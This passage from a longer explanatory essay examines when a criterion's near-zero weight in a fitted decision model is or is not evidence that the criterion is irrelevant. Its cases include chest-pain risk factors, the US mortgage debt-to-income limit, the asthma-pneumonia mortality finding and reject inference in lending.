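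Swing weighting improves on the importance rating by including each criterion's range in the question. An analyst asks the tenant to imagine a flat at the worst level on every criterion, with rent of £1,300 and a commute of 60 minutes. The tenant names the criterion they would most like to move from its worst level to its best, and that swing gets 100 points. They then score the other swings against it. A tenant with the tastes described above would give rent 100 points and the commute 50. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. To compare a fitted linear model with these answers, the analyst multiplies each raw coefficient by the range used for that criterion in the question, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

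Without such a question, people tend to neglect the range. In experiments published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people who rated importance directly adjusted their ratings too little when a criterion's range changed.

The range also depends on which options people think to include. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, interviewed eleven stakeholders about the future energy supply of a German university. They broke the stakeholders' objectives into measurable quantities, used these to generate 691 different energy systems, and evaluated the systems by the stakeholders' preferences. In a short list of similar systems, an objective could look unimportant only because every system did about equally well on it.

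A weakness of swing weighting is that it assumes the value of one improvement does not depend on the others. A flat needs both electricity and running water to be habitable. If the tenant starts from a flat with neither, adding just one achieves little, so both swings might get close to zero points.

### Vetoes and thresholds

A threshold is a level at which a criterion starts or stops counting. A veto criterion has a threshold below which the case fails, whatever its other scores.

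Suppose a jar of food is good only if it passes both a seal test, x₁, and a contamination test, x₂. Each test is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and y is 1 for a good jar and 0 for a bad one. Contamination has always entered through a bad seal, so no jar at the factory has yet failed only the contamination test.

| Seal test (x₁) | Contamination test (x₂) | Share of jars | Good jar? (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
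| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 0 under the rule, but never observed |

To fit these records perfectly, a linear model y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ has to satisfy three equations:

a + b₁ + b₂ = 1

a + b₂ = 0

a = 0

The only solution is a = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, so the fitted model is y = x₁. It makes no errors and gives the contamination test a weight of zero, even though the test result has a correlation of 0.5 with y. If a dirty filling machine later contaminates some well-sealed jars, the model will give them a score of 1, the same as a good jar.

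A more flexible formula would not have solved the problem. The first formula and the true rule, y = x₁x₂, both fit every jar in the records, and only a sealed but contaminated jar could distinguish them. Shuffling the contamination results would leave the first formula's predictions perfect but make the true rule's predictions wrong for 10% of jars, so the test would appear unimportant under the first formula and important under the true rule.

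Even when the records include such jars, the linear form can itself keep the weight on the contamination test low. If 1% of jars are sealed but contaminated and 49% pass both tests, the best linear fit gives the contamination test a weight of 0.08. It scores the sealed, contaminated jars at 0.91 and the good ones at 0.98. The product x₁x₂ would score the contaminated jars at 0.

Drug regulators face a similar problem when they weigh benefits against risks. Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov (2021), in *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compared several formulas that combine the two into one score. Each criterion first gets a value u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The linear formula is the usual weighted sum, and the product formula is

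score = u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₖ^wₖ

where the w's are the weights. A zero on any criterion makes the product zero. A third formula, the Scale Loss Score, adds up the terms (1/u)^w and prefers the drug with the lowest total. A zero on any criterion makes that total infinite.

Suppose benefit and safety each have a weight of 0.5 in a comparison of two drugs. One drug has the best possible benefit (1) and the worst possible safety (0), and the other has 0.45 for both. The linear scores are 0.50 and 0.45, so the dangerous drug wins. The product scores are 0 and 0.45, so the other drug wins. In simulations by Menzies and colleagues, the product formula and the Scale Loss Score gave more intuitive recommendations than the linear formula in most scenarios. That finding depends partly on their premise, taken from earlier work, that nobody wants a drug with extreme risk or almost no benefit. Overseers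 who would accept extreme risk for a dying patient might prefer the linear result.

In the product formula, the smaller a criterion's weight, the less a low value on it reduces the score. With a weight of 0.5, a safety value of 0.01 multiplies the score by 0.1. With a weight of 0.05, the same value multiplies the score by 0.79, so a near-total failure of safety lowers the score by only about a fifth. A developer who fits the weights and finds a small one for safety has therefore lost most of the veto that safety had over the score.

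An explicit rule avoids that dependence. In ELECTRE, a family of decision methods that Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s, an analyst can set a veto threshold for each criterion. An option that is worse than another by more than the threshold on that criterion cannot outrank it, whatever its other merits. The analyst sets the threshold separately from the weight, so even a criterion with a small weight can block an option.

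Vetoes based on unreliable tests can reject many good cases, however strong those cases are otherwise. If each test wrongly fails 5% of good cases, ten independent tests will together reject about 40% of them. A veto also treats two nearly identical cases very differently if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. And it rules out every trade-off, which overseers may regret when a case has a tiny failure and a very large benefit. Developers of reward models face the same choice between vetoes and trade-offs when they decide whether an answer's helpfulness can ever make up for harm.

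### The rules people described for kidneys

Interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest that many people think in thresholds. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee and chose one patient from each of three pairs. The descriptions covered the years of life a patient would gain, dependants, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

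Three participants cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others counted waiting time only when it was between 5 and 10 years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live that long on average. Several ignored small differences. One ignored a two-year gap in waiting time because the same two patients differed by five years in expected life gained. Another decided by years of life gained and considered dependants only if those years were close. Two participants counted a patient's children only if the children or the patient were young.

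Any of these rules can produce a near-zero weight. If every comparison in a dataset is between a patient with one dependant and a patient with two, someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependants will appear to give dependants no weight. A few participants suggested using some features only as tie-breakers. Such a feature would decide every tie but have almost no weight in a dataset with few ties.

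Afterwards, participants rated how well five descriptions matched their own method. Most rated if-then rules and adding up weighted features highest, and many chose the weighted features as the closest match. But they could say which features counted for more without being able to give precise weights. Four participants changed their opinions during the discussion. One had said that working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

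This evidence comes from 20 people describing their own reasoning, the kind of report Nisbett and Wilson distrusted. Three choices per person are also too few to test one formula against another. The interviews show how people justify their choices, but a linear formula might still predict those choices fairly well.

### When a linear fit reverses the order of two criteria

Kitch and Shah cite the kidney interviews as a reason to doubt linear models, and prove that a linear fit can rank two criteria in the wrong order. Their theorem covers two yes-or-no criteria and ratings with no random error. Even when evaluators prefer a case that passes only the first criterion to one that passes only the second, the fitted formula can give the second criterion more weight. The fitted weights can also differ when evaluators treat the two criteria exactly alike.

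For example, suppose reviewers give a research proposal 100 points if it is both feasible and novel, 12 if it is only feasible, and 0 otherwise. Half of the proposals are only feasible, 10% are only novel, 20% are both and 20% are neither. The best linear fit is

score = −20 + 40 × feasible + 60 × novel

Novelty gets the larger weight, although the reviewers give some credit for feasibility alone and none for novelty alone. Many proposals are only feasible, and their low scores pull down the weight of feasibility. Few are only novel, so they have less effect on the weight of novelty. Collecting more proposals in the same proportions would not change the result.

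Kitch and Shah apply the theorem to a study in which Jacqueline Lane and colleagues used regression weights to compare two groups of evaluators. Lane and colleagues concluded that people with expertise in only one of the relevant fields put too much weight on novelty, compared with people who had expertise in both. Kitch and Shah point out that the reverse could be true. The theorem shows only that such an error is possible, and they do not show that it happened here.

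They also prove that additive models cannot represent some reasonable preferences, even with interaction terms. For these preferences, they describe the best achievable error as comparable to random guessing, up to a constant factor. That factor can be very small, and the proof guarantees only that the average squared error is at least about 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Showing that simple formulas fail in practice therefore requires data.

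Their own method assumes only that the overall score never falls when one criterion's mark rises and the others stay the same. Among functions with this property, it minimises the squared error plus a penalty for departing from a linear formula. The penalty can range from zero, which allows any such function, to infinity, which forces a linear one. The procedure fits the function to three-quarters of the data under a range of penalties, keeps the penalty that best predicts the remaining quarter, and refits the function to all the data.

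If the true preferences are linear, the method's error is at most a constant multiple of linear regression's. If they are not, the method can still learn them, though it may need a lot of data. Kitch and Shah's bound on the error shrinks roughly with the k-th root of the number of ratings, where k is the number of criteria. With six criteria, halving that bound takes about 64 times as many ratings.

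The test of the method used 332,349 Tripadvisor reviews from 2019, in which guests rated hotels overall and on six criteria, including service, location and cleanliness. The average squared prediction error fell from 0.245 with linear regression to 0.217. Most of the remaining error was variation between reviews that no rising function of the six ratings could explain. The rest of the error fell by 69%, from 0.041 to 0.013. The method therefore described what guests value much better, but predicted their overall ratings only slightly better.

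With the other marks fixed at three stars, raising service from one star to two affected the overall rating more than the same step in any other plotted criterion. Moving from four stars to five made almost no difference for any of the plotted criteria. A model fitted only to hotels with good service could therefore give service a near-zero weight, but if a manager neglected service because of that weight, the hotel's ratings would soon fall.

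Interactions were clearer in 75,859 peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers marked each paper for contribution, soundness and presentation, and gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10. By Shapley values, contribution supplied 47% of the three marks' predictive power, and neither of the other two had a share close to zero. Raising the mark on one criterion by a point raised the overall rating by about 0.4 points when the other marks were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 points when they were 3 or 4. The procedure chose no penalty, and the fully linear model had the largest error of the settings tried.

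The fitted function describes the reviewers as a group, and individual reviewers departed from it by a median of about 0.8 points. Kitch and Shah used a simplified model of the conference to estimate that applying the common function to every reviewer's marks would change 16% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. The reviewers may have had good reasons for some of these departures, such as a strength or flaw that none of the three marks covered.

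The monotone method cannot recover a veto if the data include no case where it applied. In the jar example, the method's assumption implies only that a sealed, contaminated jar scores between 0, the score of a jar that fails both tests, and 1, the score of a jar that passes both. The procedure gives the jar the midpoint, 0.5, unless it selects the fully linear setting. It may select that setting, which also fits the factory's records perfectly, and then the jar scores 1. The factory could get the missing information by asking its inspectors to judge a few hypothetical jars that are sealed but contaminated.

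## Cases where the criterion does not help prediction

A near-zero weight is sometimes correct. A criterion x is genuinely irrelevant to an outcome y if, for every combination z of the other criteria,

P(y | x, z) = P(y | z)

In other words, anyone who already knows z learns nothing more about the outcome from x. A near-zero weight supports that claim only under four conditions:

1. The target is the outcome that the overseers care about.
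2. The data come from the kind of people the model will score.
3. The measurements of the criterion are accurate, and its values vary enough for an effect to show.
4. Adding the criterion to the others does not improve the predictions, whether it enters as a straight line, a curve or an interaction.

A redundant criterion also meets the fourth condition, but only while the other criteria carry its information. No dataset can prove that a gain is exactly zero, but overseers can ask how large a gain would change a decision and whether the data rule out a gain of that size. The answer depends on the decision, so a criterion can be useless for one purpose and valuable for another.

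### Heart risk factors in patients with chest pain

Smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and a family history of heart disease raise the risk of coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Emergency department doctors have long used the same list to help decide whether a patient's chest pain comes from an acute coronary syndrome, which is a heart attack or a sudden loss of blood supply that may lead to one.

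*Utility of the History and Physical Examination* (Dezman, Mattu and Body, 2017) reviews studies of whether the classic risk factors for coronary disease help predict an acute coronary syndrome. One of these, by Jayes and colleagues (1992), drew on 5,773 patients at six hospitals and examined the risk factors of the 1,743 who had no obvious coronary disease. Among men, diabetes multiplied the risk of an acute coronary syndrome by 2.4 and a family history of heart attack multiplied it by 2.1. The other classic factors made no significant difference among men, and none of the classic factors did among women. By comparison, a complaint of chest pain multiplied the risk by 12.1, and one kind of abnormality on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, multiplied it by 8.7.

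Later studies report a finding's likelihood ratio, which is its frequency among patients with the disease divided by its frequency among patients without it. In *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt*, 29% of patients with an acute coronary syndrome had diabetes, compared with 12% of the others, so the ratio for diabetes was 29/12 = 2.4. Multiplying the odds of disease before the finding by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a finding with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

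In *The role of cardiac risk factor burden in diagnosing acute coronary syndromes*, Han, Lindsell and their colleagues (2007) analysed 10,806 US emergency patients, of whom 8.1% had an acute coronary syndrome. They counted how many of the five risk factors each patient had, and found that the count's diagnostic value depended on age. The table converts their likelihood ratios into probabilities for a patient whose initial probability is 8.1%, although younger patients would start lower.

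| Age | Ratio with no risk factors | Probability | Ratio with four or more | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.17 | 1.5% | 7.39 | 39% |
| 40 to 65 | 0.53 | 4.5% | 2.13 | 16% |
| Over 65 | 0.96 | 7.8% | 1.09 | 8.8% |

The count had almost no predictive value among patients over 65, but it was a strong though imprecise predictor among those under 40, with a ratio of 7.39 (95% interval 3.09 to 17.67). A model with one weight for all ages would miss this difference. If most of its training cases were elderly, the weight could be near zero, which would be wrong for the young.

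In *Do risk factors for chronic coronary heart disease help diagnose acute myocardial infarction* (2008), Richard Body and colleagues studied 804 patients with suspected cardiac chest pain in Manchester. Of the patients with no risk factors, 12.2% were having a heart attack, compared with 21.3% of those with four or five. The number of risk factors had an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. Dezman and colleagues give the figure as 0.59, which is still poor.

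These studies meet the first two conditions well, because their target was the acute event itself and their patients were the ones emergency doctors have to diagnose. Their measurement is weaker, because a yes-or-no record does not distinguish a light smoker from a heavy one and a simple count weights all five factors equally. In Manchester, smoking by itself roughly doubled the odds of a heart attack, even though the count was nearly useless.

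The evidence on the fourth condition is indirect, because the likelihood ratios measure how well the risk factors predict by themselves, not how much they would add to an ECG and a blood test. A weak predictor usually adds little to strong ones, but there are exceptions. In Dawes's data on couples, for example, two poor predictors of happiness made a useful one when combined.

The remaining uncertainty hardly matters for deciding whether to investigate further. Dezman and colleagues put the generally acceptable risk of a missed acute coronary syndrome below 1%. The risk for a Manchester patient with no risk factors was far above that level, so doctors had to test patients whether or not they had risk factors. The uncertainty does matter for deciding whether risk factors are strictly irrelevant. A likelihood ratio of 2.4 would raise a diabetic patient's probability of acute coronary syndrome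 from 8.1% to about 17%, and in patients under 40 the number of risk factors does help predict the condition.

### Lifetime risk and the cause of today's pain

A factor can double someone's risk of a heart attack and still not help to diagnose one. Suppose that each year 2 in 1,000 non-smokers and 4 in 1,000 smokers go to hospital with a heart attack, while 20 in 1,000 non-smokers and 40 in 1,000 smokers go with chest pain from another cause, such as a chest infection. Heart attacks then account for 9% of the visits in both groups (2/22 and 4/44), so knowing whether a patient smokes does not help a doctor judge whether the pain comes from a heart attack.

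If smoking had no effect on the other visits, heart attacks would account for 4/24, or 17%, of the smokers' visits, and knowing that a patient smokes would be useful. So a risk factor helps with diagnosis only to the extent that it raises the rate of heart attacks more than the rate of other visits for chest pain. People who know they have high cholesterol may also be quicker to seek help for a harmless pain, which would make high cholesterol even less useful for diagnosis.

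The age pattern also has a plausible explanation. Heart attacks are very rare in young people without risk factors, so the factors distinguish well between young patients at high and low risk. They are less useful for this by age 65, because many people with none of the five factors also have diseased arteries.

*ACS and cardiac risk factors* (Mattu, 2007) recommends using the classic risk factors to predict long-term risk but finds them of limited use for ruling out an acute event. An ECG and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, measure the heart's current condition. In a 2004 review that Dezman and colleagues summarise, one new ECG abnormality had a likelihood ratio of 22 for a heart attack.

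### Why the HEART score still counts risk factors

Emergency doctors use the HEART score to decide which patients with chest pain can go home. It gives up to two points each for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. *Clinical Characteristics, Risk Score Distribution, and Hospitalization Status in Emergency Department Patients*, a 2026 paper, calls it one of the most widely validated tools for chest pain.

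Low scores identify patients who are unlikely to have a major cardiac event in the following weeks, and long-term risk can matter more to that forecast than to a diagnosis. Some evidence also suggests that risk factors are modestly associated with the acute event itself. Hess and colleagues studied 2,718 emergency patients, and Dezman and colleagues report odds ratios for acute coronary syndrome of 2.35 for high cholesterol, 2.00 for high blood pressure, 1.75 for diabetes and 1.33 for smoking.

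However, the success of the whole score does not prove that each part contributes. The designers of HEART chose the points from clinical experience and the medical literature, so the two points for risk factors are a stated weight rather than a learned one. Troponin and the ECG could account for most of the score's predictive power.

Another score, EDACS, comes closer to the pattern that Han and Lindsell found. It gives points for risk factors only to patients aged 50 or under who have at least three factors or known coronary disease. *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* raises a concern about the result, using the example of a 50-year-old smoker with high blood pressure who arrives sweating and in pain. Most doctors would suspect an acute coronary syndrome, but EDACS gives him 13 points, none of them for smoking or blood pressure, and classes him as low risk.

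### The 43% debt limit

A borrower's debt-to-income ratio is the share of monthly pre-tax income that goes on debt payments, including the new mortgage. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required US mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that each borrower could repay. Loans that meet the definition of a "qualified mortgage" give the lender legal protection against claims that it failed to make this judgement. In 2013 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, included a maximum ratio of 43% in the main definition.

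According to CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020), the Bureau knew when it adopted the limit on the debt-to-income ratio in 2013 that delinquency rises gradually with the ratio, with no natural cutoff between affordable and unaffordable loans. The Federal Reserve Board had also suggested that the ratio might predict little once a lender knew the borrower's credit history, the loan type and the loan's size relative to the home's value.

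For years the limit had little effect on most of the market, because the Bureau exempted loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages, could buy or guarantee. The exemption was temporary. The Bureau estimated that ending it would affect about 957,000 loans a year, or 16% of the mortgages made in 2018, and that some of the borrowers would pay more or get no loan.

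In December 2020 the Bureau replaced the limit on the debt-to-income ratio with a test based on the loan's price. Most loans can now qualify if their annual percentage rate, which combines interest and certain fees, is less than 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark for comparable loans to low-risk borrowers. The threshold is higher for smaller loans. Lenders must still verify income and debts, and consider either the debt-to-income ratio or the income left over after debts.

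### The default data behind the price test

The Bureau's main measure was early delinquency, meaning that a borrower fell at least 60 days behind within two years. Among home-purchase loans made between 2002 and 2008, the rate rose from 2% for the cheapest loans to 14% for the most expensive, and from 3% at the lowest debt-to-income ratios to 9% at the highest. Among loans made in 2018, it rose from 0.2% to 4.2% by price and from 0.4% to 0.9% by ratio. In both periods, early delinquency varied more with price than with debt-to-income ratio.

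The Bureau also sorted the loans by price and ratio together. These are some of the early delinquency rates for 2002–2008:

| Price above benchmark (percentage points) | Ratio 0–20% | Ratio 41–43% | Ratio 44–45% | Ratio 61–70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.75–0.99 | 4% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| 1.50–1.74 | 7% | 13% | 15% | 20% |
| 2.00–2.24 | 6% | 15% | 17% | 26% |

For the cheapest loans, delinquency did not vary with the ratio, so a model fitted only to them would be right to give it no weight. For loans priced 2 to 2.24 points above the benchmark, delinquency more than quadrupled between the lowest and highest ratios. But crossing the old legal limit, from a ratio of 41–43% to one of 44–45%, added no more than two percentage points to delinquency in any price band.

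The ratio seems less relevant in the 2018 figures. Among the most expensive loans, delinquency was 4.4% for ratios of 26–35% and 4.2% for ratios of 44–50%. But the Bureau had followed most of those loans for less than two years, in a growing economy, and fewer than 0.5% of the loans had ratios above 50%.

The CFPB did not claim that the ratio was irrelevant, and an earlier CFPB assessment had found that higher ratios raised expected early delinquency regardless of the other underwriting criteria. In the final rule, the CFPB said it was not deciding which measure predicted loan performance best. It chose price because it wanted to balance repayment against access to credit, and because a lender can calculate price more easily than it can determine what counts as income.

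### How well the ratio predicts default

Comparing the ratio with price is an unfair test of the ratio, because lenders generally consider the ratio when they set the price. If the ratio adds little to a prediction once price is known, the lender may already have used that information. The Bureau accepted that price reflects the ratio and saw this as an advantage, since price also reflects things that can offset heavy debts, such as savings and a good credit score.

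The lenders that the rule is meant to restrain also have some control over price. The Bureau acknowledged that some lenders would set prices just below the threshold, and that the test would be looser in a boom. One academic who commented on the proposal examined mostly subprime loans from the housing bubble and found that over half of those made from 2003 to 2005 would have passed the price test with the two-point limit first proposed.

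A better test controls only for criteria that do not already include the ratio. *Ability to repay a mortgage*, by Frame, Gerardi and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Banks of Dallas and Atlanta, did this with about 30 million loans made between 2000 and 2015 and acquired by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It compared borrowers whose ratios were at least 43% with borrowers at 36% or below, controlling for credit score, loan-to-value ratio and loan purpose. It defined default as falling 90 days behind within three years. The high-ratio group's default rate was 31–58% higher in calm periods and 77–99% higher for loans made between 2004 and 2011, which were exposed to the housing crash.

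The ratio therefore fails the fourth condition when the other criteria are credit score and loan-to-value ratio. Its effect was smallest in good years, when a developer would be most tempted to drop it.

But relative increases can make a small effect sound large. Supporters of the price test cited an analysis in which borrowers with ratios of 45–50% had only two more defaults per thousand than borrowers at 40–45%. The Urban Institute, a research centre, found that the ratio's link with default was real but weak among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many borrowers with small deposits. Credit scores predicted default much better. According to DS News, 3.3% of the borrowers with the highest scores fell at least 90 days behind over five years, compared with 12% of those with the lowest.

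Whether a criterion helps also depends on what the model is trained to predict. A consumer group told the Bureau that people pay their mortgage ahead of other bills, so mortgage delinquency understates hardship. It cited a study of people with a mortgage, a car loan and credit cards. Over two years, 0.81% fell 90 days behind on the mortgage and 4.26% on a bank card.

Freddie Mac (2022) compared two prediction targets using data on 488,268 first-time buyers. The debt-to-income ratio was the strongest of eight predictors of a fall of at least 60 points in the borrower's credit score, but only a secondary predictor of falling 90 days behind on the mortgage. Two regulators who fit models to the same borrowers could therefore reach different conclusions about the ratio if one was worried about lenders' losses and the other about strained households.

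Freddie Mac also split the ratio into its parts. With the other parts held fixed, committing an extra 10% of income to credit-card payments roughly doubled the odds of a 60-point fall. The same amount in student-loan payments cut the odds by about 28%, perhaps because graduates' earnings grow faster. The ratio adds these debts together, so its weight averages opposing effects, and a low weight could hide a strong effect of card debt.

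### The ratio in 2026

The price test was still in force in June 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What 30 Million Applications Reveal about Mortgage Denial Thresholds* (2026). That month the Bureau sent a request for information on access to mortgages to the White House budget office for review. *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB* (Furlan Nunes, 2026) reported that industry experts expected more flexible repayment rules for small lenders. The request the Bureau issued in July instead covered mortgage disclosures, the right to cancel a refinancing, and reverse mortgages (Wolak, 2026, *CFPB seeks input on mortgage disclosures and TRID rules*).

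Lenders still use the ratio. The St. Louis Fed economists examined more than 30 million applications for home-purchase loans from 2018 to 2024. The refusal rate rose by less than half a percentage point at a ratio of 43%, but jumped by 15 to 17 points at 50%. In 2024, lenders refused more than 80% of applicants with ratios above 60%.

Borrowers just above the 43% limit on the debt-to-income ratio default only slightly more often than borrowers just below it. That is a good reason not to let the limit decide whether a loan qualifies, but it doesn't justify giving the ratio zero weight in a model that must also score applicants at 60%. Records of past loans contain few such borrowers because lenders turned most of them away.

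## Data that hide a criterion's effect

A lender that refuses most high-debt applicants has few records of how they repay, and those records may be unrepresentative. If it approves such applicants only when something else about the application is reassuring, the approved ones will repay well and debt will look harmless. Hospitals can hide a criterion's effect in a similar way when they give extra treatment to the patients they worry about most, because the treatment can improve those patients' outcomes. In both settings, a model can give a criterion almost no weight because people had already acted on it successfully. A model can also give almost no weight to a criterion that hardly varies in the data or was measured badly, even if nobody acted on it.

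### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. It used records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts picked 46 variables, including asthma, that they knew or suspected were linked to death from pneumonia.

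One of the eight methods produced if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, this method produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. A logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, also gave asthma a negative weight.

In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma probably notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals would have admitted most of them immediately, perhaps straight to intensive care.

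Treatment can make a criterion's fitted weight exactly zero. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and would kill 18% of patients with asthma if they received the same care. If extra care lowers the death rate of asthmatic patients by 8 percentage points, 10% of each group die and the fitted weight for asthma is zero. If it lowered the rate by 10 points, only 8% of asthmatic patients would die, and asthma would appear protective, as it did in the project's data. If a hospital concluded from the zero weight that asthma adds no risk and stopped the extra care, deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients would rise from 100 to 180.

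Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those patients received the extra care too. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) tested sets of rules on 4,352 patients held back from the fitting. One set classed 35% of them as low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died. That 1% death rate met the clinicians' target, but these patients had all been in hospital.

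Both papers acknowledge the gap. Cooper and colleagues state that they had to assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. Sending patients home at random would test this assumption, but they consider such a trial unethical because some severely ill people would lose hospital care. They suggest instead randomising which doctors can consult the model and comparing how the two groups' patients fare.

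The doctors knew which patients got extra care, but none of the model's 46 variables recorded treatment after admission. This mattered because the project meant to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would be right to count asthma as lowering risk, but the same weight would be dangerous in a model used for admissions.

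The project chose logistic regression over its neural networks, even though the networks were the most accurate models. A developer could change the asthma weight in the regression by hand, but nobody could see what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with some interaction terms to the same records. It had an AUC of 0.857, versus 0.843 for logistic regression, and its curves were easy to inspect. Asthma again appeared to lower risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained those patterns as well.

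They suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In the example above, removing the term would leave asthma with a weight of zero, but the right weight for an admission decision is 8 percentage points. If every asthmatic patient received the extra care, that figure cannot be estimated from the hospital's records. It would have to come from asthmatic patients who did not receive that care, or from a medical judgement.

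Some treatment effects can be detected in the data. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, a reanalysis of the same pneumonia database, looked for sudden jumps in the death rate as a blood measurement rises, and for ranges where risk falls when it should rise. Untreated risk probably rises smoothly with blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, so a jump at one level suggests that doctors change the treatment there. This check would not have caught the treatment effect for asthma, because a yes-or-no criterion has no curve to inspect.

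### Other explanations for the asthma result

The intensive-care explanation was the doctors' informed guess, and later research gives reasons to doubt it. *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease* (Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues, 2014) compared 2,700 asthmatic pneumonia patients in Swiss hospitals with pneumonia patients of the same age and sex who had no chronic lung disease. In hospital, 1.4% of the asthmatic patients and 4.8% of the others died.

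The Swiss study then checked whether close medical attention could explain why fewer patients with asthma died. Patients with heart failure also see doctors often, so they should have benefited too, but 12.5% of them died, compared with 9.4% of their matched controls. This is only indirect evidence, because heart failure is itself dangerous and doctors may mistake the symptoms of pneumonia for heart trouble. The data also did not record how ill patients were on arrival or whether they went to intensive care. If doctors admit people with asthma for milder pneumonia, fewer of them will die whatever care they get.

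*Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (Zein and Erzurum, 2017) reports on non-smokers treated in US hospitals for pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and several social factors, patients with asthma had 59% lower odds of death, and their odds were lower for each type of infection. They also had 20% lower odds of entering intensive care, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intensive care saved them. Milder illness on admission could explain both findings, but Zein and Erzurum favour a biological explanation, in which the overactive immune response in asthma helps to fight infection.

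*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers only patients already in intensive care with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so differences in access to intensive care cannot explain its results. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Only 125 patients had stable asthma, and after adjustment the reduction in risk could have been from 3% to 56%. Among 17 patients having an asthma attack, 35% died. A single yes-or-no variable for asthma combines the stable patients with those having an attack, though the two groups' risks may differ in opposite directions from the risk of patients without asthma.

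*Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) found no benefit, reporting that asthmatic patients were younger than other pneumonia patients and had similar outcomes.

The doctors may therefore have been wrong that asthma makes untreated pneumonia more deadly. But all of these studies followed people in hospital, so none shows that patients with asthma would be safe at home. Until someone has that evidence, the doctors' objection is a good reason not to use the fitted weight for admissions, even if their explanation is mistaken.

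### Loans that lenders refused

A lender observes repayment only among the applicants it approves. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have been bankrupt and that 20% of them would default, compared with 5% of other applicants. Loan officers interview the bankrupt applicants and approve the 250 who have secure jobs, but they never record job security in the database. The approved applicants default at a rate of 5%. The 750 whom the officers refuse would have defaulted at a rate of 25%.

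In the repayment records, bankrupt borrowers default as often as others, so a model fitted to those records gives bankruptcy a weight of zero. If the lender then replaces its officers with the model, it will also approve the 750 bankrupt applicants the officers rejected, expecting about 38 of them to default when about 188 would.

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid, so that a developer can include them when fitting the model. The methods differ mainly in their assumptions about people whose repayments nobody observed.

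| Method | What the developer does | What it assumes | Estimated default rate for the 750 (true rate 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Uses a model of approved borrowers to label the refused applicants, then refits | Approved and refused people with the same recorded details default equally often | 5% |
| Reweighting | Counts an approved borrower more heavily if the lender refused most similar applicants | The same | 5% |
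| Parcelling | Multiplies the predicted default rate of refused applicants by a chosen factor | The factor is right | 10% with a factor of 2 |
| Selection model | Fits approval and default together, allowing unrecorded facts to affect both | The statistical form is right, and preferably something affected approval but not default | Depends on the form chosen |
| Outside records | Looks up how refused applicants repaid other lenders | Those who found credit elsewhere are typical of the rest | Depends on who found credit |

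Reweighting fails in this example because it counts each approved bankrupt borrower as four applicants but leaves the default rate among them at 5%. It would work if the officers had used only facts in the database and had approved at least some applicants of every kind. David Hand and William Henley argued in 1993 that lenders cannot do reliable reject inference from their own records without further assumptions of this sort, and lenders cannot confirm those assumptions from the records either.

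Better evidence comes from lenders that approved people they would normally have refused. John Banasik, Jonathan Crook and Lyn Thomas (2003) obtained data from a lender that had accepted almost everyone for a time. They found a minimal difference in accuracy between a model fitted to all the applicants and one fitted only to those the lender would usually have approved. But with even stricter selection, models fitted only to the safest applicants predicted less well across the whole pool, and tests on similarly safe applicants could make them look far more accurate than they were.

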